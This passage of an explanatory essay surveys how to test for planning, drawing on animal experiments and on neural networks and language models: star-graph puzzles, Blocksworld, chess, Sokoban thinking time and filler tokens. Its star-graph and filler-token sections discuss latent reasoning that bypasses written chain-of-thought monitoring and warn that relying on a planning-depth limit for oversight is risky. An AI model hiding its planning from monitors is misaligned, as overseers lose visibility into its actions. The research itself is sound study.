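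They also scanned the participants' brains. In the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had linked to model-free learning, the signal reflected both kinds of value, in proportions that matched each person's behaviour. One possible explanation is that a planning process trains a habit process, which then stores the results and acts on them without further planning. Similarly, the chess network learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, which does plan.

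### Habits that imitate planning

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) used simulated choosers to demonstrate a weakness of the two-step task in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*. They started from the practical problem that planning gave no advantage on the original task. A model-based program won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free one on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice, so an animal would have no reason to make the effort of planning. They therefore simplified the task and made the difference between good and bad choices larger. Common transitions now happened 80% of the time, and each screen had a single option. One screen gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped every 50 trials. The model-based program now won 64.9% of the time and the model-free one 59.4%.

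But on this version even the simple model-free program seemed to plan, although it never took transitions into account. Once it has learned which option is better, it usually picks that option and will probably pick it again. Picking the better option also leads to more wins after common transitions and more losses after rare ones, and a planner repeats its choice after these same trials. Akam and colleagues could remove this false sign of planning by including in the analysis a tendency to repeat correct choices.

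No such correction works against a more sophisticated habit. A chooser could follow fixed rules, going left after a win on pink or a loss on blue, and right after a win on blue or a loss on pink. If it chooses left, lands on blue and wins, it goes right next, just as a planner would. Yet it never considers where left or right will lead, and it could learn its rules through model-free reward learning alone. Researchers can distinguish it from a planner by checking the effect of trials before the last one, which influence a planner's choices but not this chooser's.

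A more sophisticated "latent-state" chooser uses all its recent wins and losses to estimate which screen is currently the good one, and has one habit for each case. It won as often as the planner and passed the test that exposes the four rules. Akam and colleagues could still tell it from a planner by comparing how well models of each fitted the choices, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials. Real experiments are much smaller, and real animals may mix strategies.

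The usual two-step result is strong evidence for planning over simple model-free choice, but very weak evidence for planning over latent-state habits, which predict the result almost as well. This matters less for the human results, because people do only about 200 trials and already know how the task works, so they have little opportunity to develop such habits. It matters much more for animals with long training, and for neural networks, which may practise a task millions of times. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) took the two-step pattern as a sign that the language model GPT-3 used a deliberate, model-based approach, but the pattern alone can't support that conclusion.

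One remedy is to swap the transitions occasionally, so that left starts leading mostly to blue. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an experiment with this design. After a swap, the rule "win on pink, go left" is wrong, while a planner only has to learn the new transitions and can then choose as before. A habit could still succeed if it depended on both which screen was good and which way the transitions ran, but it would be more complicated, and the experimenter can complicate it further by adding more combinations.

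### Stored predictions

Between habit and planning there is a third possibility, in which an animal stores predictions of where it will end up and combines them with current rewards when it chooses. Researchers call these stored predictions the successor representation. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains, an animal can learn them by much the same updating that a model-free learner uses for values. In a simplified form, the value of being in situation s is

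V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

Here R(s′) is the reward in situation s′, and M(s, s′) is how often the animal expects to visit s′ after s if it behaves as usual, with later visits counting for less.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that shows where this differs from planning. People learn two sequences of pictures, each followed by a reward. For example, A, B, C leads to 10 points and D, E, F leads to 1 point. The experimenter then changes something, but shows only the later part of each sequence, starting from B or E. Finally, people choose whether to start from A or D.

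In one version, the rewards change places, so C now gives 1 point and F gives 10. A successor learner still predicts that A leads to C, but it has learned that C is worth only 1, so it correctly switches to D. In the other version, the rewards at C and F stay the same, but B now leads to F and E leads to C. The learner has seen these changes when starting from B and E, but its stored prediction is still that A leads to C, so it chooses A and gets 1 point.

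| What changed | Model-free learner | Successor learner | Model-based planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rewards | Stays with A | Switches to D | Switches to D |
| Which picture comes third | Stays with A | Stays with A | Switches to D |

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, found in two studies that people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed sequences, and concluded that people partly rely on stored predictions. They call this reliance a more cognitive kind of habit. Slow learning could also explain the result, since a planner that learns about sequences more slowly than about rewards would also do worse when the sequence changes. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, published in October 2026, simulates such a planner as one of several competing models.

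The successor representation also limits what devaluation can show. A rat that has stored "pressing leads to this food" will press less once the food disgusts it. This requires look-ahead but not search, because the rat doesn't have to imagine a sequence of events. To detect anything beyond stored predictions, a tester has to change what each action or event leads to, as well as the value of the outcomes.

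### A network whose training was model-free

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, gave the two-step task to a recurrent neural network, which carries activations from one step to the next. At each step the network received the current observation and its last action and reward. They trained it by a model-free method over many runs of the task, then fixed its weights and tested it.

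The network's weights were fixed, so it could adapt to wins and losses only through its activations. It still showed the model-based pattern, as did eight separately trained copies. So we can't infer from a network's training method how the trained network chooses. "Model-free" describes how the weights changed during training, and the resulting weights may implement a different way of learning and choosing.

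It doesn't follow that the network planned. In this version of the task, one screen's chance of giving a reward was always 1 minus the other's, which is ideal for a latent-state habit, and the network had plenty of practice. Wang and colleagues could rule out the four fixed rules, because trials further back also affected the network's choices, but they acknowledged that they could not rule out the latent-state habit. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier report of this work, described the behaviour as model-based only "if interpreted following standard practice in neuroscience".

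They therefore built a harder test. A network moved through 32 connected locations whose layout never changed. One location was worth 5 points, ten were worth 1, and the other 21 were worth −1. In every round the researchers shuffled these values, showed them to the network, and gave it five steps to compute before its first move. The values can be arranged in more than a billion ways, far more than the number of training rounds.

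The network played almost perfectly with arrangements it had never seen. It beat a program that took the shortest path to the 5 points and one that used a successor representation. The successor program's stored predictions are based on the assumption that it will keep behaving as before, which is a poor assumption when new rewards require a new route. The network's estimate of its future reward became more accurate over the five steps, and information about its first action began to appear in its activations before it moved.

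This is much better evidence of planning than the two-step result, because the researchers tested two plausible shortcuts and both did worse. However, it comes from a single trained network, and the layout never changed, so we don't know whether the network could have handled a new one. They also didn't alter the activations that seemed to encode the coming action, so we can't tell whether those activations caused it.

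### Sequences in the hippocampus

Neuroscientists have tried to observe planning more directly in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. It contains place cells, neurons that each fire mainly when the animal is in a particular place. Researchers can record many of these cells at once and decode which place their activity represents, much as a probe decodes information from a network's activations. The decoded place is sometimes different from the animal's current location.

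Johnson and Redish reported in 2007 that when rats paused at a choice point in a maze, place cells for locations ahead briefly became active. The position these cells represented moved down one arm and then the other, as if the rat were considering each. In 2013, Pfeiffer and Foster studied rats that had to return to a remembered goal in an open arena. Before a rat set off, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced the route it was about to take, even when it had never gone to that goal from that starting point. *Is there a pilot in the brain?* cites both experiments as support for the idea that place cells play a role in planning paths.

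These sequences are good evidence that the brain encodes possible future paths. However, activity that predicts a choice may not reflect a plan. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, a rat's brain activity in the corridor shared by both routes predicted which way the rat would turn. But if a task requires a rat to alternate between left and right, a memory of having just gone left predicts a right turn as well as a plan would.

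Many of the rapid sequences are called replay because they repeat paths the animal has already taken. They occur during bursts of fast electrical activity called ripples. In 2012, Jadhav and colleagues used electrical stimulation to disrupt ripples in awake rats that were learning an alternation task, and the rats did worse at the turns that depended on remembering where they had just been.

This shows that something around the time of ripples matters for behaviour, but it may not be planning. In *Disrupting neural activity related to awake-state sharp wave-ripple complexes prevents hippocampal learning*, Nokia, Mikkonen and colleagues (2012) taught rabbits to blink in response to a signal, a task that involves no route. The rabbits learned especially poorly when a bright light came on just after their ripples. If disrupting activity around ripples harms memory, it could harm navigation without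 interfering with any plan.

The harm doesn't appear in every task, either. *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* (Deceuninck and Kloosterman, 2024) found no effect on rats that repeatedly had to learn new locations. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a familiar goal even without a working hippocampus. Disruption, like ablation in a neural network, only removes activity. A more convincing experiment would replace the sequence for one route with the sequence for a second and see whether the animal took the second route.

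### Does replay show where the animal will go?

If rats plan by replay, what they replay should be related to their next choice. Gillespie and colleagues tested this in 2021, using a maze with many arms in which the rewarded arm changed from time to time. What the rats replayed before choosing was unrelated to the arm they then chose. They more often replayed places where they had found reward before or that they had not visited recently. This suggests that replay was helping to preserve memories.

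*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* reports a similar result from a maze where one arm gave shocks. Almost all replay occurred while the rats waited at the reward site between trials, and it did not favour the safe arm or the shock arm. Two of the four rats had a few replays just before the choice. One of these rats had two, both running up the shock arm, and it then chose the safe arm.

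Human brains may use replay both to plan and to preserve memories. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that people replayed possible future paths before a choice, and did so more when planning was more useful. After learning the result, they more often replayed paths they had not taken recently. An experiment that measures replay mostly after a reward may therefore miss planning that happens before a choice. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* (Pfeiffer, 2018) raises the possibility that some replay is a by-product of how the neurons are connected and serves no purpose at the time.

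A replay that doesn't match the animal's next choice is not necessarily evidence against planning. Someone who imagines a route, realizes it is blocked and takes another has planned, even though a recording of the imagined route would predict the wrong choice. The rat that replayed the shock arm and then avoided it might have been doing the same.

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar built this idea into a network model published in 2024. At each point in a maze, their network could either move or spend time rehearsing a sequence of actions drawn from its current habits. The result fed back into the network's activations. The network became more likely to take the first step of the imagined route if that route reached the goal, and less likely if it failed. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes the corresponding proposal for the brain, in which the frontal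 cortex and striatum start with a model-free way of choosing, and information from the hippocampus gradually improves it until further improvement is no longer worth the time.

The model's rehearsed sequences resembled replay in rats, which shows that replay could serve planning, but not that it does. If the claim that replay is planning is compatible with an animal either following the replayed route or avoiding it, then neither result alone is strong evidence for the claim. But the model predicts more specifically that animals will follow a replayed route more often when it reaches the goal than when it doesn't.

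## Building a behavioural test that shortcuts cannot pass

Nobody knows everything that a raven or a rat learned before an experiment began. With a small neural network, a tester can choose all of the training data. With any network, a tester can write thousands of new problems. This makes it possible to build problems that the network can solve only by looking ahead:

1. Make the right first step depend on something a known number of steps away.
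2. Remove local cues, so that all the options look the same from close up.
3. Use new problems in the test, so that stored answers don't help.
4. Work out what score guessing would give.
5. Work out how the rival strategies would score on the same problems.

### The star graph

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a puzzle called the star graph. Several branches of equal length, each a chain of numbered nodes, run out from a start node. The target is the last node of one branch, and the network has to name the first node on the way to it.

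Suppose that the start is node 7 and that the three branches are 12–4–9, 3–15–8 and 11–2–6. The network doesn't see a drawing. It gets a shuffled list of connected pairs:

4 9, 7 3, 2 6, 12 4, 15 8, 7 11, 3 15, 7 12, 11 2

It also gets the start, 7, and the target, 6. One way to solve the puzzle is to trace the path backwards. Node 6 is paired with 2, node 2 is also paired with 11, and 11 is paired with the start, so the answer is 11. The network has to solve the puzzle in its activations, because it writes only the answer. Xu and colleagues call the number of nodes in each branch the planning depth, which is 3 here.

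Nodes 3, 11 and 12 each have two connections and lead into branches of the same length, and the numbers and the order of the pairs are random, so nothing near the start reveals the answer. This symmetry matters because networks readily pick up local cues. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied how transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn to tell which nodes in a graph are connected. Depending on the training graphs, the networks learned either a general method or a rule of thumb based on how many connections each node had.

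The test graphs also have to be new to the network. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network trained on one fixed graph can store it as a kind of map. The network might then use the map to pick the right branch without tracing a path. Xu and colleagues therefore relabelled every graph at random and kept the test graphs out of the training data.

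Branches of two nodes don't work. If the branch is 11–6, the list contains the pair "11 6", and the network can find the target and copy the number beside it. At a depth of 3, the same rule gives node 2, which is wrong. Xu and colleagues excluded two-node branches for this reason. The scores of the rival strategies are easy to work out for graphs with five branches:

| Strategy | Two nodes per branch | Four nodes per branch |
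|---|---|---|
| Name any neighbour of the start | 20% | 20% |
| Name the neighbour of the target | 100% | 0% |
| Name the node with the most connections | 0% | 0% |
| Recall a memorised graph, or else guess a neighbour of the start | 20% | 20% |
| Trace the path back from the target | 100% | 100% |

With four nodes per branch, only tracing does better than 20%. A high score is therefore strong evidence of look-ahead, since the network must have used the far end of a branch to choose the first step. It isn't evidence of search, because the target lies on only one branch and a network that traces backwards from it never has to compare alternatives. A network trained on many star graphs may also have learned tracing as a fixed routine that it can't use on any other problem.

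### Correcting for guessing

An accuracy of 60% is mediocre when there are two branches and impressive when there are ten. Xu and colleagues therefore convert accuracy into a skill score, where k is the number of branches:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

For k = 5 and an accuracy of 0.6, the skill is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. A network that solved half of the graphs and guessed on the rest would get this score, since it would solve 50% of the graphs and guess another 10% correctly. With two branches, the same accuracy would give a skill of only 0.2.

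A skill above 0 could still be due to luck. Xu and colleagues count a network as planning at some depth only if guessing would do as well in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tests. With ten branches and 100 graphs, guessing would give about 10 right answers, and the network needs at least 26.

### Can networks learn to solve it?

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the star graph as a minimal test of look-ahead and reported that the networks trained on it failed completely. The networks had to give the whole path rather than just the first node. In training, they predicted each node after seeing the correct nodes before it, which is the standard way to train language models.

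This allows a shortcut. Once the network has seen the first node of the right branch, it can find the pair that begins with that node, copy the other number, and repeat this to the end of the path. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. Only the first node requires look-ahead, and the cheat removes most of the pressure to learn to look ahead, because the network can get all the later nodes right without knowing where the path leads. When the network has to write the path by itself, it picks a branch at random and follows it to the end, whether or not it leads to the goal.

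*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes this happening during training. The network used the cheat to learn the middle of the path. It memorised the training graphs to predict the first node, and its accuracy on that node stayed at chance for new graphs.

The cheat can also mislead a tester. Suppose there are five branches of five nodes each, and the tester shows the network the correct path so far and scores each node it predicts. A network that uses the cheat gets the last four nodes right every time and the first node right 20% of the time. It averages 84%, even though it does no better than chance on the first node. This is why Xu and colleagues ask for only the first node.

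Saparov, Pawar and colleagues had more success with a wider range of graphs in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024). Their training data mixed problems that needed little look-ahead with problems that needed a lot. Xu and colleagues report that even small networks trained this way managed at least 15 steps almost perfectly in a single pass. However, the task became harder for the networks as the graphs grew, and making the networks larger didn't help.

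Xu and colleagues tested whether networks could find the method without easier problems to build on. They trained each network on graphs of a single depth and rewarded only the right first node. They could not train GPT-5.4, so they tested it as it was, with its written reasoning switched off.

| Network | Preparation | Greatest depth with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | Trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs | 3 |
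| Qwen 2.5-7B | Trained further on 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | Trained further on 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Trained further on 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Trained further on 100 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | No examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

So models can handle short branches better than Bachmann and Nagarajan's result suggested, but a huge increase in size added only a few steps to the branch length they could handle. Larger models mostly improved at handling more branches. The small transformer failed with ten branches even at a depth of 3, while Qwen 2.5-7B solved those graphs perfectly.

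The limits in the table are less certain than they look. At a depth of 6 with no examples, GPT-5.4 got 25 of 100 graphs right with ten branches, one short of the threshold. It also scored above chance with two, three, four and five branches. Its skill scores correspond to about 207 right answers out of 500, compared with about 138 expected from guessing. Luck is very unlikely to explain that difference, so GPT-5.4 probably had some ability at a depth of 6 that the strict test for each number of branches did not detect.

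### Discovering a strategy and carrying it out

Xu and colleagues trained models on graphs of depth 6, 7 or 8, and these models never did better than guessing. Models trained on graphs of depth 5, however, could solve some graphs of up to depth 8. This suggests that such models can carry out the longer computation but do not discover it when trained on the deeper graphs alone.

The likely reason is that partial progress does not increase reward. On a branch of six nodes, a network that traces three steps back from the target still can't identify the correct neighbour of the start, so it is rewarded no more often than one that guesses. If the training data includes shorter branches, a network can be rewarded for learning to trace two or three steps, then extend the method to longer branches.

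Other results suggest that the difficulty is in discovery. Saparov and colleagues found that their networks stored, for each node, the set of nodes reachable from it, and merged these sets from layer to layer. If each layer joins two stretches of path that the previous layer found, the distance covered can double with each layer, so a few layers are enough for a long path. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle graphs up to 3^L steps across, or 27 steps for three layers. Xu and colleagues also taught their small transformer to write out the path backwards, then gradually removed the written steps from its training. It learned to solve graphs of depth 6 in its activations, though only with two branches.

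Wrong answers can also be evidence of planning. When Xu and colleagues tested their trained models on branches that were too long, some scored below chance. But 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors were nodes further along the correct branch. It had found the right branch and stopped tracing too early, which is strong evidence of look-ahead that the score alone doesn't show.

A poor score therefore doesn't show that a network can't plan to that depth, especially if it trained on only a few examples or only on hard ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise the limits, and they gave GPT-4o just 100 graphs.

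### Have newer models passed the limit?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026, does much better than earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports its results on 37 sets of tasks. In one, which requires following a chain of up to ten links, Astra solved all 1,000 problems, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. Astra also solved 70% of problems based on the Tower of London, a puzzle psychologists use to study planning, while GPT-5.5 solved 37%.

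Neither task is a star graph, but tracing a path back from the target also involves following a chain, so Astra could probably do it at greater depths than GPT-5.4 if it discovered that method. These results don't show whether it would.

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes a smaller, informal test with newly written questions. In one, the model must identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Without written reasoning, Astra always answered correctly, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the furthest downstream capital on the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. The post suggests that Astra may benefit from a looped design, in which activations pass through the same layers more than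 once. Saparov and colleagues had proposed looped transformers as a way to make search easier to learn.

These questions test the recall of linked facts more than planning, and they may allow shortcuts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) warn that a model can seem to combine two facts when it is relying on having seen them together in training. They add that apparent limits can also mislead if the experiment is very unlike the way frontier models are trained. Xu and colleagues argued that a shallow limit on latent planning would force models to write down their complex plans, where people could monitor them. The Astra results make it risky to rely on a limit of seven steps.

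### Blocksworld and the trouble with familiar words

Many claims about planning in language models are based on a puzzle called Blocksworld. Labelled blocks stand in towers on a table, and the player must reach a given arrangement by moving one uncovered block at a time. *PlanBench* (2022), a widely used set of planning tests, includes Blocksworld problems, and early versions of GPT-4 failed most of its tests.

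Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues concluded that language models cannot plan by themselves. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument as saying that a language model has no internal model of the world with which to work out what its actions would do. Related work held that these models instead retrieve rough versions of plans in their training data. Kambhampati thinks they can still help with planning, for example by suggesting ideas to a conventional planning program.

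Renaming the terms in a problem can test whether a model is planning or retrieving plans. In one renamed version of Blocksworld, called Mystery Blocksworld, the actions are "attack", "feast", "succumb" and "overcome". In an example from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the player can attack an object only if "province", "planet" and "harmony" are true. The problem's structure is the same, so a planning program is unaffected, but a model that retrieves plans about blocks no longer has the familiar words to match.

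Models before OpenAI's o1-preview solved at most a few percent of the Mystery problems and none of those with random names. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview, an early model trained to write out long reasoning, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery ones and 37.3% of those with random names.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses much harder problems than PlanBench. Its Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, while PlanBench's have at most five. It introduces 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld, Sokoban and goods delivery, and then replaces every name with random letters.

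| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planning program | 234 | 234 |

These scores show that language models can produce correct plans by themselves. But the stronger models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the scores are not evidence of latent planning.

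Gemini's reasoning also showed that it often recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains despite the random names, so it could have drawn on what it had learned about them. This doesn't seem to have helped much, because renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven both in those four domains (from 104 to 97) and in the four that it never recognised (from 141 to 134).

### Shortcuts that survive renaming

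Random names remove cues from words, but a model can still use rules that depend on the structure of a problem. In Blocksworld, a player can always put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up. This works whatever the actions are called, without predicting which of two plans will turn out better. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often did this. They counted any valid plan as a success, so the rule could score as well as careful planning.

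Counting the actions shows whether a model is using this rule. In one of Bohnet and colleagues' problems, 50 blocks stand in six towers and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16. Moving each of these to the table takes two actions, and placing block 3 takes two more, so the shortest plan has 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 = 22 actions. Dismantling every tower first would take 2 × 44 + 2 = 90 actions.

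Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some very large problems, including some with over 100 blocks to stack. It also did so when they rewrote the problems as abstract graphs, with no mention of blocks or towers. They take this as evidence of genuine reasoning about structure, but a simple rule also gives the shortest plan for most of their problems. In those problems, no tower contained more than one of the blocks to be stacked, so it is always shortest to clear whatever covers each of those blocks and then stack them in order. Bohnet and colleagues used this fact to calculate the shortest plans without searching, and a model could do the same.

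They also tried problems with two such blocks in each tower, where the rule can waste moves. Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. We would expect this from a model that applies a good rule outside the conditions that make it optimal. A planner that couldn't handle the extra complexity might also show this pattern, but the result is still more informative than all the problems on which the rule and a planner would give the same plan. Bohnet and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model is repeatedly applying a pattern.

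### Why strong chess is not enough

Chess seems to demand look-ahead, and networks now play it extremely well without an external search program. Ruoss and colleagues trained one to grandmaster level on the results of Stockfish's searches. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network, BT4, that also plays at grandmaster level, choosing each move in a single pass. BT4 won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2100.

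Unlike a star graph, a chess position has many useful local cues, such as an undefended piece or a king with no room to move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) shows a position in which its network finds the only move that draws. The move sets up a fortress, a defence that the stronger side can never break through. Working this out move by move could take an enormous search, but a network that had seen many fortresses might simply recognise one.

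Puzzles with a known solution length don't solve the problem. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* tests BT4 on puzzles that take from one to five moves to reach checkmate. In a mate in five, the winning side makes five moves and the opponent makes four replies, but the first move might also be the most obvious check on the board, in which case the solution length doesn't show how far ahead the network looked. Random choice among the legal moves isn't a useful baseline either, because a network with any decent set of chess habits would easily beat it.

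A fairer chess test would first apply those habits to the same puzzles and keep only the positions where they lead to a move that is wrong because of something several moves later. Even then, a network might have learned habits that the tester didn't think of. For an earlier Leela network, the best evidence of look-ahead came from its activations rather than its results.

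## Testing whether more thinking time improves the choice

A network needs time to work out its move by looking ahead. A tester can therefore give it the same problem repeatedly and vary only how much it computes before it acts. If the network plans, extra computation should improve its choice and help more on problems that need longer plans. The benefit should level off once the plan is complete.

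Suppose a planner in a maze traces two squares of a route in each round of computation. It needs five rounds if the cheese is 10 squares away, and a sixth doesn't help. If the cheese is 30 squares away, it needs 15 rounds. A network that takes whichever corridor points towards the cheese chooses no better after 15 rounds than after one.

### What else improves with time

A network might make several rough guesses and go with the majority. If each guess between two corridors is right 70% of the time, a majority of three independent guesses is right 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. These gains also level off eventually. But voting only helps when a single guess is more likely to be right than wrong. In a maze where a misleading corridor cuts each guess's accuracy to 40%, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time, and a majority of five 32%. A planner, by contrast, should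 improve with more time on those mazes.

Extra time may also let a network correct its initial representation of the current board. A recurrent network starts each problem with nothing stored, and it may need several rounds to register where everything is. It would need more rounds on a crowded board, and extra time would stop helping once the representation was correct.

Serial calculation is harder to distinguish from planning. Adding 4,968 and 7,357 in your head takes longer than adding 8 and 7, because each carry depends on the one before. Extra time helps more with the longer sum, and it stops helping when the sum is finished. We would expect the same pattern from a planner, but addition doesn't involve any future action or outcome.

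If more thinking time improves a network's choices, that is mainly evidence against shortcuts that give their answer at once. We can learn more by varying the length of the plan while keeping the problems otherwise similar, and by including control problems that need as much calculation but no look-ahead.

### A network that gets extra steps in Sokoban

Sokoban is a good game for this test because mistakes can be permanent. The player moves around a grid and has to push every box onto a target, but can push only one box at a time and can never pull. A box against an outer wall can only slide along the wall, because the player can't get behind the box to push it away. If no target lies along that wall, the level is lost, though the player may not get stuck until many moves later.

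In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on levels of 10 by 10 squares with four boxes. A network earned 10 points for completing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. The researchers used model-free training and gave the networks no search program or simulator.

Their main network has three layers, each of which holds a grid of activations that matches the layout of the board. A layer updates the activations at each square using what it has stored there, what is stored nearby and the current picture of the level. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move, and keeps its activations for the next move. If s is the stored activations, i is the picture and f is one run through the layers, then

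s(now) = f(f(f(s(before), i), i), i)

The network applies the same f three times, so it can repeat a calculation and build on its last result. Guez and colleagues call this network DRC(3,3), for three layers and three repeats. A smaller version, DRC(1,1), has one layer that runs once per move.

They judged planning by what a network does rather than by how it works. They argued that a planner should cope with new problems, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra thinking time.

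### New levels and small training sets

On levels that were not in the training data, DRC(3,3) did better than networks of other designs, including three with a planning procedure built in.

| Network | Planning structure built in | Levels solved after 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep network without memory) | None | 14% | 96% |
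| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates possible futures | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC | Resembles a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Value Iteration Network | Resembles a route-finding algorithm | 12% | 56% |

DRC(3,3) also handled more boxes than it had seen in training. With seven boxes instead of four, its performance fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for DRC(1,1) and 34% for I2A in an earlier report.

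Guez and colleagues trained the networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels to measure how well they learned from little data. With 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) solved 6.5% fewer of the test levels than of its training levels. The gap was 33.5% for DRC(1,1), so much more of what it had learned applied only to the training levels. With only 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on their training levels. Guez and colleagues think a small set has too few easy levels for a network to learn from first. A lack of easy examples is also the likely reason that networks could not learn the longer star graphs on their own.

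These results rule out memorised levels as the main explanation, but they don't reliably distinguish networks that plan from those that don't. The ResNet solved 96% of the test levels without any memory from one move to the next, so either it looks ahead within a single move or most of these levels can be solved with learned habits alone. All three networks with built-in planning structures did worse than the ResNet and the plain convolutional network, so scores on this test don't track how much planning is built into a network.

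DRC(3,3) also performs about three times as much computation as DRC(1,1) and has around 300,000 more parameters. When Guez and colleagues trained both networks to copy an expert's moves instead of earning rewards, DRC(3,3) again generalised better than DRC(1,1). A larger network with a design that suits grids might generalise better whether or not it plans.

### Ten steps before the first move

Guez and colleagues made the trained networks take no action for up to 10 steps at the start of a level. The board stayed the same, so the networks got more computation but no new information. They tested five networks on the same 5,000 levels of medium difficulty, and performance improved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network that did not arrange its activations in a grid showed no such improvement, so a pause does not help every network with a memory.

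They had made the medium set by generating new levels and keeping those that a DRC(1,1) network failed ten times in a row with its memory erased after every step. The set therefore favours levels that are hard to solve without carrying a calculation over from one step to the next. This makes a gain easier to detect, but it doesn't show how long a plan each level needs.

*Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* measured the gain from extra thinking time throughout training. The gain appeared early, then slowly faded on the easier levels only. This fits the prediction that extra time helps more on harder problems. A tester who tried a fully trained network only on easy levels could therefore miss its planning, because the network may finish its plan in the time it normally has.

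Taufeeque and colleagues found that DRC(1,1) also benefits from extra steps, as Guez and colleagues had reported. The thinking-time test therefore classes DRC(1,1), the network with the 33.5% gap, as a planner, although it is a poor one by the test of learning from little data. The gain from extra time is more direct evidence because the test compares a network with itself, so differences in size and design cannot explain the result.

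An improvement from extra thinking time doesn't show what the network was computing. Extra steps might let it extend a plan, compare two plans, or spread information about the boxes across the board. Guez and colleagues ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned to emulate a planner almost perfectly. Perhaps it shouldn't for someone who only wants good moves in familiar levels. But none of the four claims about planning follows from a 5% gain, and researchers later had to examine the network's activations during the extra steps to find out what changed.

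### Dots instead of thoughts

A language model gets most of its thinking time by writing. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only so much in one step of computation. To solve a complex problem, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as part of its input. Each extra word therefore gives the model more computation and a place to store intermediate results.

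Researchers can separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of written notes by using filler tokens, such as a row of dots. The model can compute while it processes the dots, but the dots contain no notes. In 2023 a LessWrong post reported that language models mostly gained nothing from filler. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) trained models to use it and found that it could help them under some conditions. When the training mixed filler with reasoning steps adapted to each problem, models given filler did no better than the baseline on problems of length 12 and 14. At length 10, one of these models scored above 95%, but it still scored 93.0% with a tenth of the dots, so it was hardly using them.

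Newer models benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) put filler between a question and the answer. On questions that required adding two facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a two-step task about letter positions, DeepSeek V3 improved from 61% to 70%.

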